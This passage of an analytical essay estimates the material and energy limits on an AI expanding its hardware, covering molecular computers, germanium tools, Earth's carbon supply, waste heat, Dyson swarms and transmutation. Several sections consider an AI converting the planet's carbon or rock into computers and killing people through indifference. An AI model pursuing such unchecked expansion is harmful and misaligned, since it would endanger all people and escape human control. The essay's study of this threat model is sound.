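Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a cubic micrometre could hold a 32-bit computer with a few megabytes of storage, running at a billion cycles per second. Merkle and colleagues based their calculations on a clock speed of 100 million cycles per second, about a fourteenth of the A100's. A slower clock would matter little if an AI could run enough of these computers in parallel. The main attraction of these computers is that they might use very little energy.

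Merkle and colleagues estimate that friction would waste about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per operation in one joint, and about ten times as much in a whole lock. The typical energy of an atom's random motion at room temperature is over 100,000 times the lock's loss.

Besides losing energy to friction, an ordinary NAND gate loses energy by discarding information, since its output does not always determine both inputs. Each discarded bit releases at least about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, a minimum called the *Landauer limit*. *Reversible logic* avoids this minimum by keeping enough information to run the calculation backwards. Merkle and colleagues designed a reversible gate from the same links and joints.

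A gram of carbon and hydrogen would make about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ locks of the modelled size. If every lock operated 100 million times a second, friction would generate about 1.3 watts of heat. If each lock also discarded one bit per operation, the gram would generate over 150 kilowatts, far more than any cooling system could remove from it.

Drexler estimated that molecular manufacturing could cut the power needed for a given amount of computation by a factor of roughly a million, and he called this conservative. That would be hard to achieve without reversible logic. An A100 has about 54 billion transistors, runs at 1.4 gigahertz and draws 400 watts. If a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, each switch would use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so reaching the Landauer limit would cut the energy per switch by a factor of about 18,000. Chips were less efficient when Drexler made his estimate,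 but probably not by enough to make up the difference, so the rest would have to come from reversible logic or from using fewer switches per calculation.

Nobody has measured the friction in these joints. According to *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017), experiments are impossible because nobody can yet make the machines, and simulations are difficult because friction this weak takes a long time to show up. Merkle and colleagues also warn that neighbouring joints could interact and waste more energy. The clock would have to recover nearly all the energy it used to push the parts, and Merkle and colleagues did not design a clock in detail. Their friction figure is a reason to take mechanical computers seriously, but it is a poor guide to how much energy a whole machine would use.

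### Working processors made from carbon and atom-thin sheets

One advantage of electronic alternatives is that some have already been built. In 2013, Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford University used nanotube transistors to build a simple computer that could count and sort numbers. In *Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (2019), Hills, Lau and colleagues described a much larger one that ran standard 32-bit instructions on 16-bit data.

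Other laboratories replace silicon with sheets a few atoms thick. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from molybdenum disulfide, and a team at Pennsylvania State University combined molybdenum disulfide with tungsten diselenide.

| Processor | Transistors | Clock speed | Semiconductor | Other materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2013 | 178 | 1 kilohertz | Carbon nanotubes | Silicon wafer, metal gates and contacts |
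| Hills and colleagues, 2019 | Over 14,000 | Roughly 1 megahertz or less | Carbon nanotubes | Platinum, titanium, and oxides of hafnium, aluminium and silicon |
| Fudan, 2025 | About 5,900 | 1 kilohertz | Molybdenum disulfide | Gold, aluminium, hafnium oxide |
| Pennsylvania State, 2025 | About 2,000 | Up to 25 kilohertz | Molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide | Metal gates and contacts, oxide insulators |

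Each of these processors contains at least one uncommon element. The atom-thin ones depend on molybdenum, and one also needs tungsten and selenium. Selenium is rarer than any of the metals that chipmakers worry about, except the precious metals and perhaps indium. The amounts are tiny, though. A single layer of molybdenum disulfide covering a 300-millimetre wafer contains about 0.13 milligrams of molybdenum, so one tonne would cover more than 7 billion wafers.

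All four are also far slower than silicon processors, but their transistors are large and the laboratories had little practice in making them. In 2024, a group at Peking University built a small nanotube processor for AI calculations, with 3,000 transistors. The group also simulated a larger version made with manufacturing methods about 25 years old, and predicted that it would run at 850 megahertz and perform a trillion operations per second per watt. An A100 performs about 1.6 trillion per second per watt on 8-bit numbers, so nanotube processors may well be able to match silicon ones. However, the prediction leaves out much of what a complete processor needs, and no laboratory has built the larger version yet.

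One of the main obstacles to building chips from nanotubes is that typically about a third of the nanotubes grown conduct like metals. These cannot be switched off, so they ruin a transistor. Hills and colleagues removed most of them and designed circuits that tolerated the rest. A factory that placed every atom could make only the semiconducting kind that transistors need, so today's nanotube chips are probably a poor guide to how well atomically precise ones would perform.

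The platinum and titanium in the 2019 processor formed the *contacts*, where current passes between a nanotube and a wire. Current passes easily only if the electrons in the two materials have suitable energies. Platinum and palladium suit transistors that carry positive charge, and titanium helped make the kind that carry negative charge. A metallic nanotube could in principle join directly to a semiconducting one, which would remove the need for precious metals, but nobody has built a processor that way.

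Dopants are less of a problem, because mechanical logic needs none and silicon electronics need only traces. Placing them precisely is harder than obtaining them. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, note that researchers have achieved atomic precision with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

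### Why the tools contain germanium

The tools can require a scarce element even if the product contains none. In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle proposed nine molecular tools for building diamond. *Mechanosynthesis* means making chemical bonds by pushing molecules together in chosen positions. Some of the tools add carbon, and others add or remove the hydrogen that covers a diamond's surface.

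The tools contain carbon, hydrogen and germanium. A tool that adds carbon has to hold it firmly, then release it. The carbon bonds to the workpiece when the tool presses against it, and stays there when the tool pulls back if its bond to the tool is the weakest and so breaks first. Germanium forms four bonds, as carbon does, so it fits into a diamond-like tool, but it holds carbon less strongly than carbon does.

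Recent experiments on silicon support this reasoning. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) calculated that breaking the bond between germanium and carbon in their tool takes 5.21 electronvolts (a unit of energy for single atoms), compared with 5.49 if carbon replaces the germanium. They pressed a germanium tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against bare silicon 197 times, and it left the carbon behind 107 times. A tool with carbon in place of germanium pulled a silicon atom out of the surface in all 163 attempts and never left any carbon. The second tool also had shorter legs, but the lack of germanium is the likely explanation for the different results.

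Elements other than germanium may also work. Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface* describes a 2006 simulation in which a germanium tool placed a pair of carbon atoms on diamond at both 80 and 300 kelvin (about −193°C and room temperature). The project also modelled tools with silicon or tin in place of germanium. If a silicon tool proved reliable enough, even the tools would contain only common elements.

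### How far a tonne of germanium goes

The amount of germanium needed depends on how often a tool can be reused. Freitas and Merkle calculated that their nine tools could make and recharge one another from four simple chemicals: methane, acetylene, hydrogen and digermane, a gas containing germanium. A germanium atom weighs about three times as much as a pair of carbon atoms. If each tool places a certain number of carbon pairs before somebody throws it away, a tonne of germanium makes this much diamond:

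| Carbon pairs placed by each germanium atom | Diamond per tonne of germanium (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 330 |
| 1 million | 330,000 |
| 1 billion | 330 million |

Germanium would be a severe limit if each tool were used only once, because the tools would use up three times as much germanium, by mass, as the carbon they placed. But Drexler cautiously estimates that each device in a factory could perform a million operations per second. At that rate, a tool would place a billion pairs of carbon atoms in under 17 minutes. A worn-out tool would still contain its germanium atom, which the factory could recover.

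The factory would need some germanium for its first set of tools. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, proposed a factory made of many fabricators, each about 200 nanometres across. If such a fabricator were nine-tenths empty space and one-tenth diamond, with 100 germanium atoms in its tools, germanium would make up about 4 parts per million of its mass, only about three times its share in ordinary rock.

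The fabricator would contain about 230,000 times as much carbon as germanium, while the crust contains only about 130 times as much. By the formula for the limiting element, carbon would run out first, even if the builder could obtain only a thousandth of the crust's germanium. Extracting germanium from ordinary rock would take a lot of energy, but an AI would need very little germanium to begin with.

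Yudkowsky's claim about air-fed machines is more doubtful than Drexler's claim about common feedstocks. Air does not contain germanium, so the machines could not make more germanium tools from it. If each new machine needed 100 germanium atoms, a parent carrying 100,000 spare ones could supply only 1,000 descendants. To keep multiplying, the machines would need tools made entirely of elements in the air, or some way to collect germanium from dust or soil. Living things build carbon compounds without germanium, but they do not build diamond, and their enzymes often need metals.

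### Magnets, lasers and catalysts

Large electric motors often use rare-earth magnets, but molecular machines would probably use electrostatic motors, in which opposite charges pull on each other. Phoenix estimated that a 200-nanometre cube could hold electrostatic motors with a total power of one microwatt. Electromagnets work poorly at that scale. For larger machines, a factory could make electrostatic motors in huge numbers or build electromagnets from iron and a conductor.

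The indium and gallium in lasers would still be hard to replace, because placing atoms more precisely would not make ordinary silicon or diamond emit light efficiently. Lasers can instead use organic compounds, which are mostly carbon and hydrogen. In 2023, researchers at the University of St Andrews made an organic laser that ran on electricity, using a built-in organic lamp to power it. But it was far from able to replace the fast lasers in data centres, and its electrodes contained metal. Lasers may therefore still need traces of indium or gallium.

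Catalysts speed up reactions without becoming part of the product. Chemical plants use iron catalysts to make ammonia, and copper and zinc catalysts to make methanol. Both chemicals are among the feedstocks in *Unbounding the Future*. Manufacturers also grow nanotubes on tiny particles of iron, cobalt or nickel. Mechanosynthesis replaces some catalysts with force, since pushing two molecules together can supply the energy to start a reaction. If a factory still needed a catalyst, the calculation would be the same as for tools, because each catalyst atom can take part in a great many reactions.

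### Whether anyone can build the machines

The most advanced published experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. The experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally images a surface by moving a sharp metal tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current. Researchers usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes controlled chemistry difficult.

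Barrera and colleagues reversed the arrangement by scattering tall molecules over one silicon surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule acted as a tip and produced an image of the chip. In 27 of 28 trials, one of these molecules also removed a single chosen hydrogen atom from the chip without any voltage.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add carbon. Each tool held a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom, with an iodine atom protecting the end. They worked at 4 kelvin (−269°C):

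1. They knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip with pulses of voltage, leaving two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They moved a tool away from that site and used a higher voltage to remove its iodine.
3. They lined the tool up with the site, switched off the voltage, and brought the two closer in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair.
4. When a bond formed, they pulled back. The bond to germanium broke, and the carbon pair folded over to join the second silicon atom.
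5. They checked the result with a fresh tool.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. They also stacked one pair on another to make chains of four carbon atoms. The hardest step, completing two such chains side by side, succeeded 84% of the time.

Carbon and hydrogen are enough for the lock that Merkle and colleagues modelled, but it has 87,595 carbon atoms. Placing them in pairs would take nearly 44,000 operations. If each operation had a 93% chance of success, the chance of placing even nine pairs correctly in a row would be about a half. To have the same chance of completing the lock without corrections, the failure rate could be no higher than about one in 63,000 operations.

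Correcting mistakes would make the task easier. Blue and colleagues removed one unwanted silicon atom and completed their intended pattern. They also carved an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms one after another. But both teams worked on silicon surfaces, and neither built diamond or anything with moving parts. The three-dimensional parts of a lock might also require reactions that nobody has tried.

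The experiments have not shown that tools can be reused, either. Cowie and colleagues moved to a new tool after each transfer, so their process is in the top row of the germanium table. Each transfer also used up an iodine atom, and they worked at 4 kelvin, which normally requires helium for cooling. Neither iodine nor helium seems essential to mechanosynthesis. The tools that Freitas and Merkle designed contain no iodine, and their calculations predicted high reliability at 80 kelvin, which liquid nitrogen can reach. Blue and colleagues have removed silicon atoms at 77 kelvin, though they have not shown that they can add carbon at that temperature.

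All these results come from one company, which holds patents and hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues say that the underlying data are not public. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* points out that Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the three main papers, so they helped to test a theory they had proposed themselves. Confirmation by an independent laboratory would make the evidence much stronger. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* reports that an outside physicist, Philip Moriarty, earlier raised technical objections to one of two routes that Freitas had proposed for making an early tool.

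Speed is another obstacle. Phoenix calculated that a single device placing a million atoms a second would take over a billion years to make a gram of product. His factory would solve this by running enormous numbers of fabricators in parallel, but he assumed that somebody had already built a reliable fabricator. Drexler also assumed a mature technology when he estimated that a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

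In 2015, Drexler did not expect such factories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised project might build them in that time. By 2026, researchers had shown that they could place individual carbon pairs at chosen positions and build very short chains from them, but they had not built a device that could make another device.

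## How much hardware the Earth and the solar system could supply

Suppose somebody builds a device that can make another device, and both are mostly carbon. Gallium and copper would then hardly matter, but the supply of carbon might become the limit instead. An element can be plentiful for today's industry and still be scarce for an AI trying to turn a planet into computers.

### Carbon and silicon in the Earth

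Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tallied the Earth's carbon. These are his figures, with a correction for the air:

| Where the carbon is | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Petroleum | 100–300 |
| Air | 790 |
| Living matter | 1,100 |
| Coal | 10,000–20,000 |
| Methane under the sea floor | 10,000–20,000 |
| Dissolved in the oceans | 38,000 |
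| Rock, mostly carbonates such as limestone | about 10,000,000 |

Freitas estimated that the air holds 520 billion tonnes of carbon, but he seems to have used carbon dioxide's share of the air by volume as its share by mass. Correcting this gives about 790 billion tonnes, and burning fuel has added more since. Later estimates of the carbon in living matter and undersea methane are lower than his. None of this changes the total much, because rock holds over a hundred times as much carbon as everything else in the table.

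The crust weighs about 25 billion billion tonnes, so carbon makes up roughly 0.04% of it by this tally, or half that by Skinner's figure. Silicon makes up 27%, nearly 7 billion billion tonnes.

The molecular lock that Merkle and colleagues modelled is 97% carbon and 3% hydrogen. The formula for the limiting element gives a maximum of about 810 billion tonnes of locks from the carbon in the air, about 72,000 billion tonnes from all the carbon outside rock, and about 10 million billion tonnes if carbonates are included. Carbon would run out before hydrogen, since the oceans contain far more hydrogen than the locks would need.

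The next table compares that limit with those of some invented silicon recipes, assuming that the builder can extract every atom in the crust:

| Recipe by mass | Element that runs out first | Maximum product, as a share of the crust's mass |
|---|---|---|
| 97% carbon, 3% hydrogen | Carbon | 0.04% |
| 70% silicon, 30% carbon (silicon carbide) | Carbon | 0.13% |
| 89% silicon, 10% aluminium, 1% carbon | Carbon | 4% |
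| 89.9% silicon, 10% aluminium, 0.1% copper | Copper | 6% |
| 90% silicon, 10% aluminium | Silicon | 30% |

So a common element does become the limit if the expansion is large enough. With the carbon design, expansion stops when more than 99.9% of the crust is still unused. With the best silicon design, it stops with 70% unused, and most of that is oxygen. An estimate based on total mass would be about 2,400 times too high for the carbon design and about three times too high for the silicon one.

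Still, carbon would be a very distant limit, because 10 million billion tonnes is nearly two million times the mass of A100 cards that could be made with all the world's copper resources.

Adding 0.1% copper to the silicon recipes cuts the maximum amount of hardware by a factor of five. At this scale, a trace ingredient that no chipmaker would think about today could determine how much an AI could build.

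### What Freitas's replicators need

Freitas asked how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world, a process he called *ecophagy*, and whether people could detect them in time. To find out which elements such machines would need, he looked at three molecular machine parts that Drexler and others had designed: a fine-positioning device, a pump and a gear. Together they contain eight elements.

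| Element | Share of the designs | Share of the human body | Share of the crust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20–58% | 22.9% | 0.032% |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 0.026% | 27.7% |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | 1.3% | 0.0046% |
| Oxygen | 4–7% | 61.1% | 46.6% |
| Sulfur | 4–8% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Phosphorus | 0–9% | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| Hydrogen | 0.6–2% | 10% | 0.14% |
| Fluorine | 0–0.8% | 0.004% | 0.03% |

Two of these "diamondoid" parts contain about twice as much silicon as carbon, so the word is a poor guide to the recipe.

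For each element, Freitas divided the share the machine needs by the share in the body or in rock, whichever was richer. The ratio was highest for sulfur, which makes up 8% of the pump but only 0.2% of living matter. A machine consuming living matter might therefore take about 41 times as long to copy itself, because it would have to collect enough sulfur. He thought designers could probably reduce the need for phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine.

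That ratio measures a delay, though, and is a poor guide to the final total. The crust contains more sulfur than carbon, and the designs need less sulfur than carbon. If a builder used all the crust and took extra nitrogen from the air, carbon would run out first for all three parts. The maximum amount of hardware would be between 0.07% and 0.2% of the crust's mass.

Freitas did not expect replicators to consume rock, because ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while current designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Living matter provides both fuel and carbon, which is about 700 times more concentrated in living matter than in rock.

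He also considered machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen that would operate on bare rock and run on sunlight. If they covered all the land and converted 30% of the light, they would have about 6,000 terawatts of power. Humanity used about 18 terawatts in 2019. If making each kilogram of machine took 100 megajoules, they could turn 60,000 tonnes of rock a second into copies of themselves. In 2.6 years they would match the mass of all living things, having converted the top centimetre of the continents.

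At the same rate, using up the crust's carbon would take over 5,000 years, and reaching the earlier table's cap on silicon would take about four million years. Energy would therefore limit an AI long before either element did, unless it brought power from somewhere else.

Machines that copied themselves using air, like the ones Yudkowsky imagined, would run short of light before carbon. Freitas calculated that the smallest ones able to survive ultraviolet radiation could copy themselves in about 46 minutes. After two days they would block the sunlight but would have used less than 0.05% of the air's carbon. New machines would then only shade old ones, so their total mass would stop doubling and grow at a steady 140,000 tonnes a second. At that rate they would take another 72 days to use up the carbon, or about 110 days with the corrected figure for the air.

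### Waste heat

Replicators that burned living matter would not have to wait for sunlight, but they would heat the planet. The last doubling is the worst, since it produces as many machines as all the earlier ones together. Freitas worked out how slow it would have to be:

**Time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates at the permitted temperature − sunlight it absorbs)**

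Freitas took Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product releases about 100 megajoules. With no limit on heat, machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds could convert the living world in about two hours. The last doubling alone would take about 20 months if warming were kept to 4°C, or about 12 days if the machines tolerated temperatures up to the boiling point of water. A process that released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram would be a thousand times faster, but Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

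The 20 months looks too long on his own assumptions. He seems to have counted 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although only 23% of it is carbon that could become machines, and the last doubling would build only half of those. Correcting for both cuts the heat by a factor of about nine and the time to little more than two months. McCluskey replied that replicators could do nearly all the damage with much less heat by cutting up living things and leaving most of the material for later. His objection matters for people's safety, but an AI that turned the carbon into hardware would still have to release the heat eventually.

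Heat limits running computers as well as building them. In Freitas's model, 4°C of warming corresponds to about 10,000 terawatts of extra heat. The model leaves out greenhouse gases, so the real warming would be larger. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) studies the same constraint for Earth-like planets whose energy use keeps growing exponentially. Nine doublings of humanity's 2019 energy consumption would almost reach 10,000 terawatts.

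Here is how much hardware that much heat would allow:

- **A100 cards as Nvidia built them.** At 400 watts each, 25 trillion cards would produce 10,000 terawatts. They would contain 34 billion tonnes of copper, nearly seven times the world's known and undiscovered resources. Copper would run out first.
- **A100 cards with aluminium heatsinks.** The same cards would need less than 2 billion tonnes of copper. Heat would be the tighter limit.
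- **Mechanical computers made of carbon.** At 1.3 watts per gram, the estimate for friction alone, the limit is about 8 billion tonnes. That would use 1% of the carbon in the air. If each lock also discarded a bit at every step, the limit would be under 70,000 tonnes.

Running the hardware on sunlight would avoid much of the extra heat, because the light would have warmed the ground anyway. But Freitas estimates that solar power on land could supply only about 6,000 terawatts, so the answer would hardly change.

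An AI might be willing to boil the oceans, which would raise the heat limit for the mechanical computers to about 280 billion tonnes. Building that many would still take only about a third of the carbon in the air, so a builder on Earth who could use carbon would reach the heat limit well before the carbon limit.

More hardware could still be useful under a heat limit, since slower machines waste less energy. If friction is proportional to speed, as designers of molecular machines usually assume, halving the speed cuts the power by three-quarters. The builder could then run four times as many machines for the same heat and get twice the computation. Computation grows with the square root of the amount of hardware, so a hundredfold increase in hardware would give ten times the computation.

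### The carbon in human bodies

Eight billion people with an average weight of 55 kilograms, children included, contain about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, which is as much as people burn as fuel every four days. The air contains about 8,000 times that amount, and carbonate rock about 100 million times.

Humanity is therefore a negligible source of atoms, and an AI would gain almost nothing by hunting people for their carbon. Carbon is over a thousand times more concentrated in a human body than in air, and it comes with usable energy. But the same is true of trees, and people hold only about a ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things.

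An AI that used everything within reach could still kill people without singling them out. Most plants cannot grow once carbon dioxide falls below about 150 parts per million, so removing two-thirds of the carbon from the air would starve people. An AI that stopped at the heat limit might need only 1% of the air's carbon, but the warming could be just as deadly.

Yudkowsky's line about atoms works better as a description of an AI's indifference to people than as a claim about how useful their bodies would be. An AI using present methods would have more use for the copper in people's wires, pipes and motors.

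### Most of the solar system is hydrogen and helium

An AI that left the Earth would have more matter and could radiate its heat into space. The amounts below are rounded textbook figures.

| Source | Mass (Earth = 1) | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 333,000 | Hydrogen and helium |
| Jupiter and Saturn | 413 | Mostly hydrogen and helium |
| Uranus and Neptune | 32 | Probably mostly water, methane, ammonia and rock |
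| Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars | 2 | Rock and iron |
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | Rock, metal and some carbon |

The four rocky planets make up about 0.0006% of the solar system's mass, and most of the rest is hydrogen and helium. Hydrogen is useful as fuel and a minor ingredient, but nobody can build a solid computer from hydrogen and helium alone. Estimates based on the solar system's total mass are therefore even further off than those based on the mass of the Earth's crust.

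Silicon is more abundant than carbon on Earth, but carbon is more abundant in the solar system as a whole. *Self-replicating factories*, a mailing-list post from 1999, points this out and concludes that builders would eventually use diamond for much of their construction. However, most of the carbon outside the Sun is in the outer planets and comets, which they would have to take apart first.

Jupiter contains about three Earth masses of carbon if all of it resembles its outer atmosphere, which is about 1% carbon by mass. That carbon would outweigh the four rocky planets combined. But lifting a kilogram out of Jupiter's gravity takes about 1,800 megajoules, 200 times as much as on Mercury. The Sun contains perhaps 800 Earth masses of carbon, but lifting a kilogram off it takes about 190,000 megajoules, and a builder would have to lift some 400 kilograms of gas to get one kilogram of carbon.

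Asteroids are much easier to leave, but their useful elements are hard to concentrate. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) argues that separating and refining the material would be harder than digging it up. On Earth, miners use gravity and water to separate minerals, and smelters rely on supplies of carbon or hydrogen to remove oxygen from metals. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might work without gravity, but nobody has tried this on an industrial scale, and both methods work poorly on fine dust that clings together. This is a strong objection to present methods. A machine that could sort individual molecules would avoid some of these problems, but it would still need energy to break the same bonds.

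### Two plans for taking planets apart

A *Dyson swarm* is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and catch most of its light. Two well-known proposals involve building something like this from planets, but they require different elements because they would produce different things.

Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, proposed surrounding the Sun with nested layers of computers. The innermost layer would run on sunlight, and each layer further out would run on waste heat from the layer inside it. He calculated that the design would take most of the silicon in Venus. If Venus is about 15% silicon, as the Earth probably is, its silicon would make a layer roughly a millimetre thick around the Sun at the Earth's distance.

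*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes a swarm that would only collect energy, for launching probes to other galaxies. Its mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it from Mercury, which they describe as 30% silicate and 70% metal, mainly iron, and they assumed that half of the planet's mass would be suitable. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, that half comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

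A mirror needs much less. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on stiffer supports, and the film alone would use about a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Aluminium would also make good mirrors. Because the material requirements are so simple, treating matter as interchangeable is a reasonable approximation for mirrors.

The work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels would power the mining of material and its launch into space, where factories would turn it into collectors that beamed power back for more mining. Each batch would take five years. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors would be one-third efficient and that a tenth of the delivered energy would go into launching material. Growth would then be exponential, and Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four.

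Lifting nearly all of Mercury on that four-year schedule would take about 14 billion terawatts for the launches alone. If just 1% of that power stayed behind as heat, the planet's surface would have to reach roughly 2,000°C to radiate it away, which is hot enough to melt iron. Keeping the surface below 700°C would stretch the job to about 150 years. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a concern but do not account for it in their schedule. Even 150 years is short for dismantling a planet, so their main idea still holds.

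Collisions could shorten the life of a finished Dyson swarm. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains that each crash would produce hundreds of fast fragments, which could hit other collectors until the swarm was dust. To prevent this, the owner would have to keep steering the collectors. *Review and Viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a much more modest swarm, based around Mars, that would match humanity's 2019 power use within fifty years.

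### Computers to use the Sun's power

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would deliver a third of the Sun's output, about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts. To use that power for computation, an AI would still need computers, which have more demanding material requirements than mirrors.

If the computers were A100 cards, they would need about 4.4 × 10²³ kilograms of copper, nearly 300,000 times as much as the Earth's entire crust contains. The mechanical computers, at 1.3 watts per gram, would need about 9.4 × 10²² kilograms of carbon, over 9,000 times as much as the crust contains. The carbon dioxide in Venus's atmosphere contains about 13 times as much carbon as the Earth's crust, but the computers would need over 700 times more than that. The interiors of the rocky planets hold more carbon, though nobody knows how much, and Jupiter has more than enough.

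Silicon would be much easier to find. The chips and memory in those A100s would contain about 4 × 10²¹ kilograms of it, less than Mercury's silicates contain. The wiring and cooling would have to use other common materials.

This reverses the result for the Earth's surface, where heat limited the carbon computers to 1% of the carbon in the air. Space has much more energy and much more room to get rid of heat, so the supply of the right element can again be the first limit. An AI in the inner solar system would have a strong reason to build with silicon or to go to Jupiter for carbon.

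Computers around other stars may be built from different materials. *A Black Cloud of Computation* (Centauri Dreams, 2021) describes a proposal to build them from the graphite and silicate dust that some dying stars shed. The star would supply both the energy and the dust, which would already be in orbit or moving outward, so nobody would have to dismantle a planet.

### Turning one element into another

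If an AI could make any element from any other, a shortage of carbon or copper would become a shortage of energy. A few reactors already bombard silicon with neutrons for chipmakers, turning a trace of it into very evenly spread phosphorus, a dopant.

Making gallium by the tonne would take far more energy than extracting it from ordinary rock. A zinc-68 atom that absorbs a neutron becomes gallium within hours, but a large accelerator uses very roughly 100 million electronvolts of electricity for each neutron it knocks out of a heavy metal target. Even if every neutron made a gallium atom, a kilogram of gallium would take about 140 million megajoules. Making the 900 tonnes the world produced in 2025 would take about 35,000 terawatt-hours, more than the IEA expects the whole world to use in 2030. By Skinner's method of estimating, extracting the same amount from ordinary rock would take about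 one five-hundredth as much energy.

A reactor would produce energy instead of consuming it, but it has at best about one spare neutron for each uranium atom it splits. Making a tonne of gallium would therefore use up more than three tonnes of uranium. Matching the 2025 gallium output would take about nine times as much fission as all the world's power reactors carry out, and would leave radioactive waste. Engineers understand the processes needed for transmutation on this scale, but mining common rock would be better for almost any element that rock contains.

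Turning hydrogen into carbon would matter far more, because the solar system has so much hydrogen. It would also release energy, about 700 million megajoules per kilogram of carbon. Stars do it in two stages, first making helium and then combining helium nuclei at around 100 million degrees in a very dense core. The Sun is still at the first stage. Fusion experiments on Earth combine two rare kinds of hydrogen into helium, and no design for a reactor that makes carbon in bulk is close to practical.

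Heat would again be a problem. Making as much carbon as the Earth's crust contains would release more than half the energy the Sun gives off in a year. An AI would have to make it slowly or far from anything it needed to protect from the heat.

### Lloyd's limit

The physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast a computer could possibly run if the only constraints were the laws of physics. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, started from a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. To perform an operation, a system has to move from one state to another that is completely distinguishable from it, and the theorem gives a minimum time for this that depends only on the system's average energy, E. The maximum speed is therefore:

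**Operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ**

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd counted all the energy in a kilogram of matter, including the energy of its mass (E = mc²), which comes to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. That much energy allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd explains in a later paper, *Computational capacity of the universe*, that splitting the work among many parts running in parallel does not raise the total.

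The formula doesn't depend on which elements the matter contains, so a kilogram of granite has the same limit as a kilogram of gallium or hydrogen.

No known design comes close to Lloyd's limit. An A100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ simple calculations per second per kilogram, about 10³⁶ times slower than the limit. The comparison is rough because one calculation on a chip involves many of Lloyd's elementary operations, but accounting for this would barely narrow the gap. Even a kilogram of molecular locks, each operating 100 million times a second, would be about 10²² times slower than the limit.

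The main obstacle to reaching the limit is that all of the computer's mass must take part in the calculation as energy. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* calls this a hypothetical limiting scenario. In ordinary matter, nearly all of that energy is in atomic nuclei that take no part in computing. One kilogram would release as much energy as a 21-megatonne bomb, and Lloyd's computer would have to contain that energy in one litre and control it precisely enough to calculate.

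Reactors already transmute a few atoms in a wafer, but nobody has proposed a workable way to build Lloyd's computer. If an AI found one, the Sun would become the best raw material in the solar system, because it has 99.86% of the mass.
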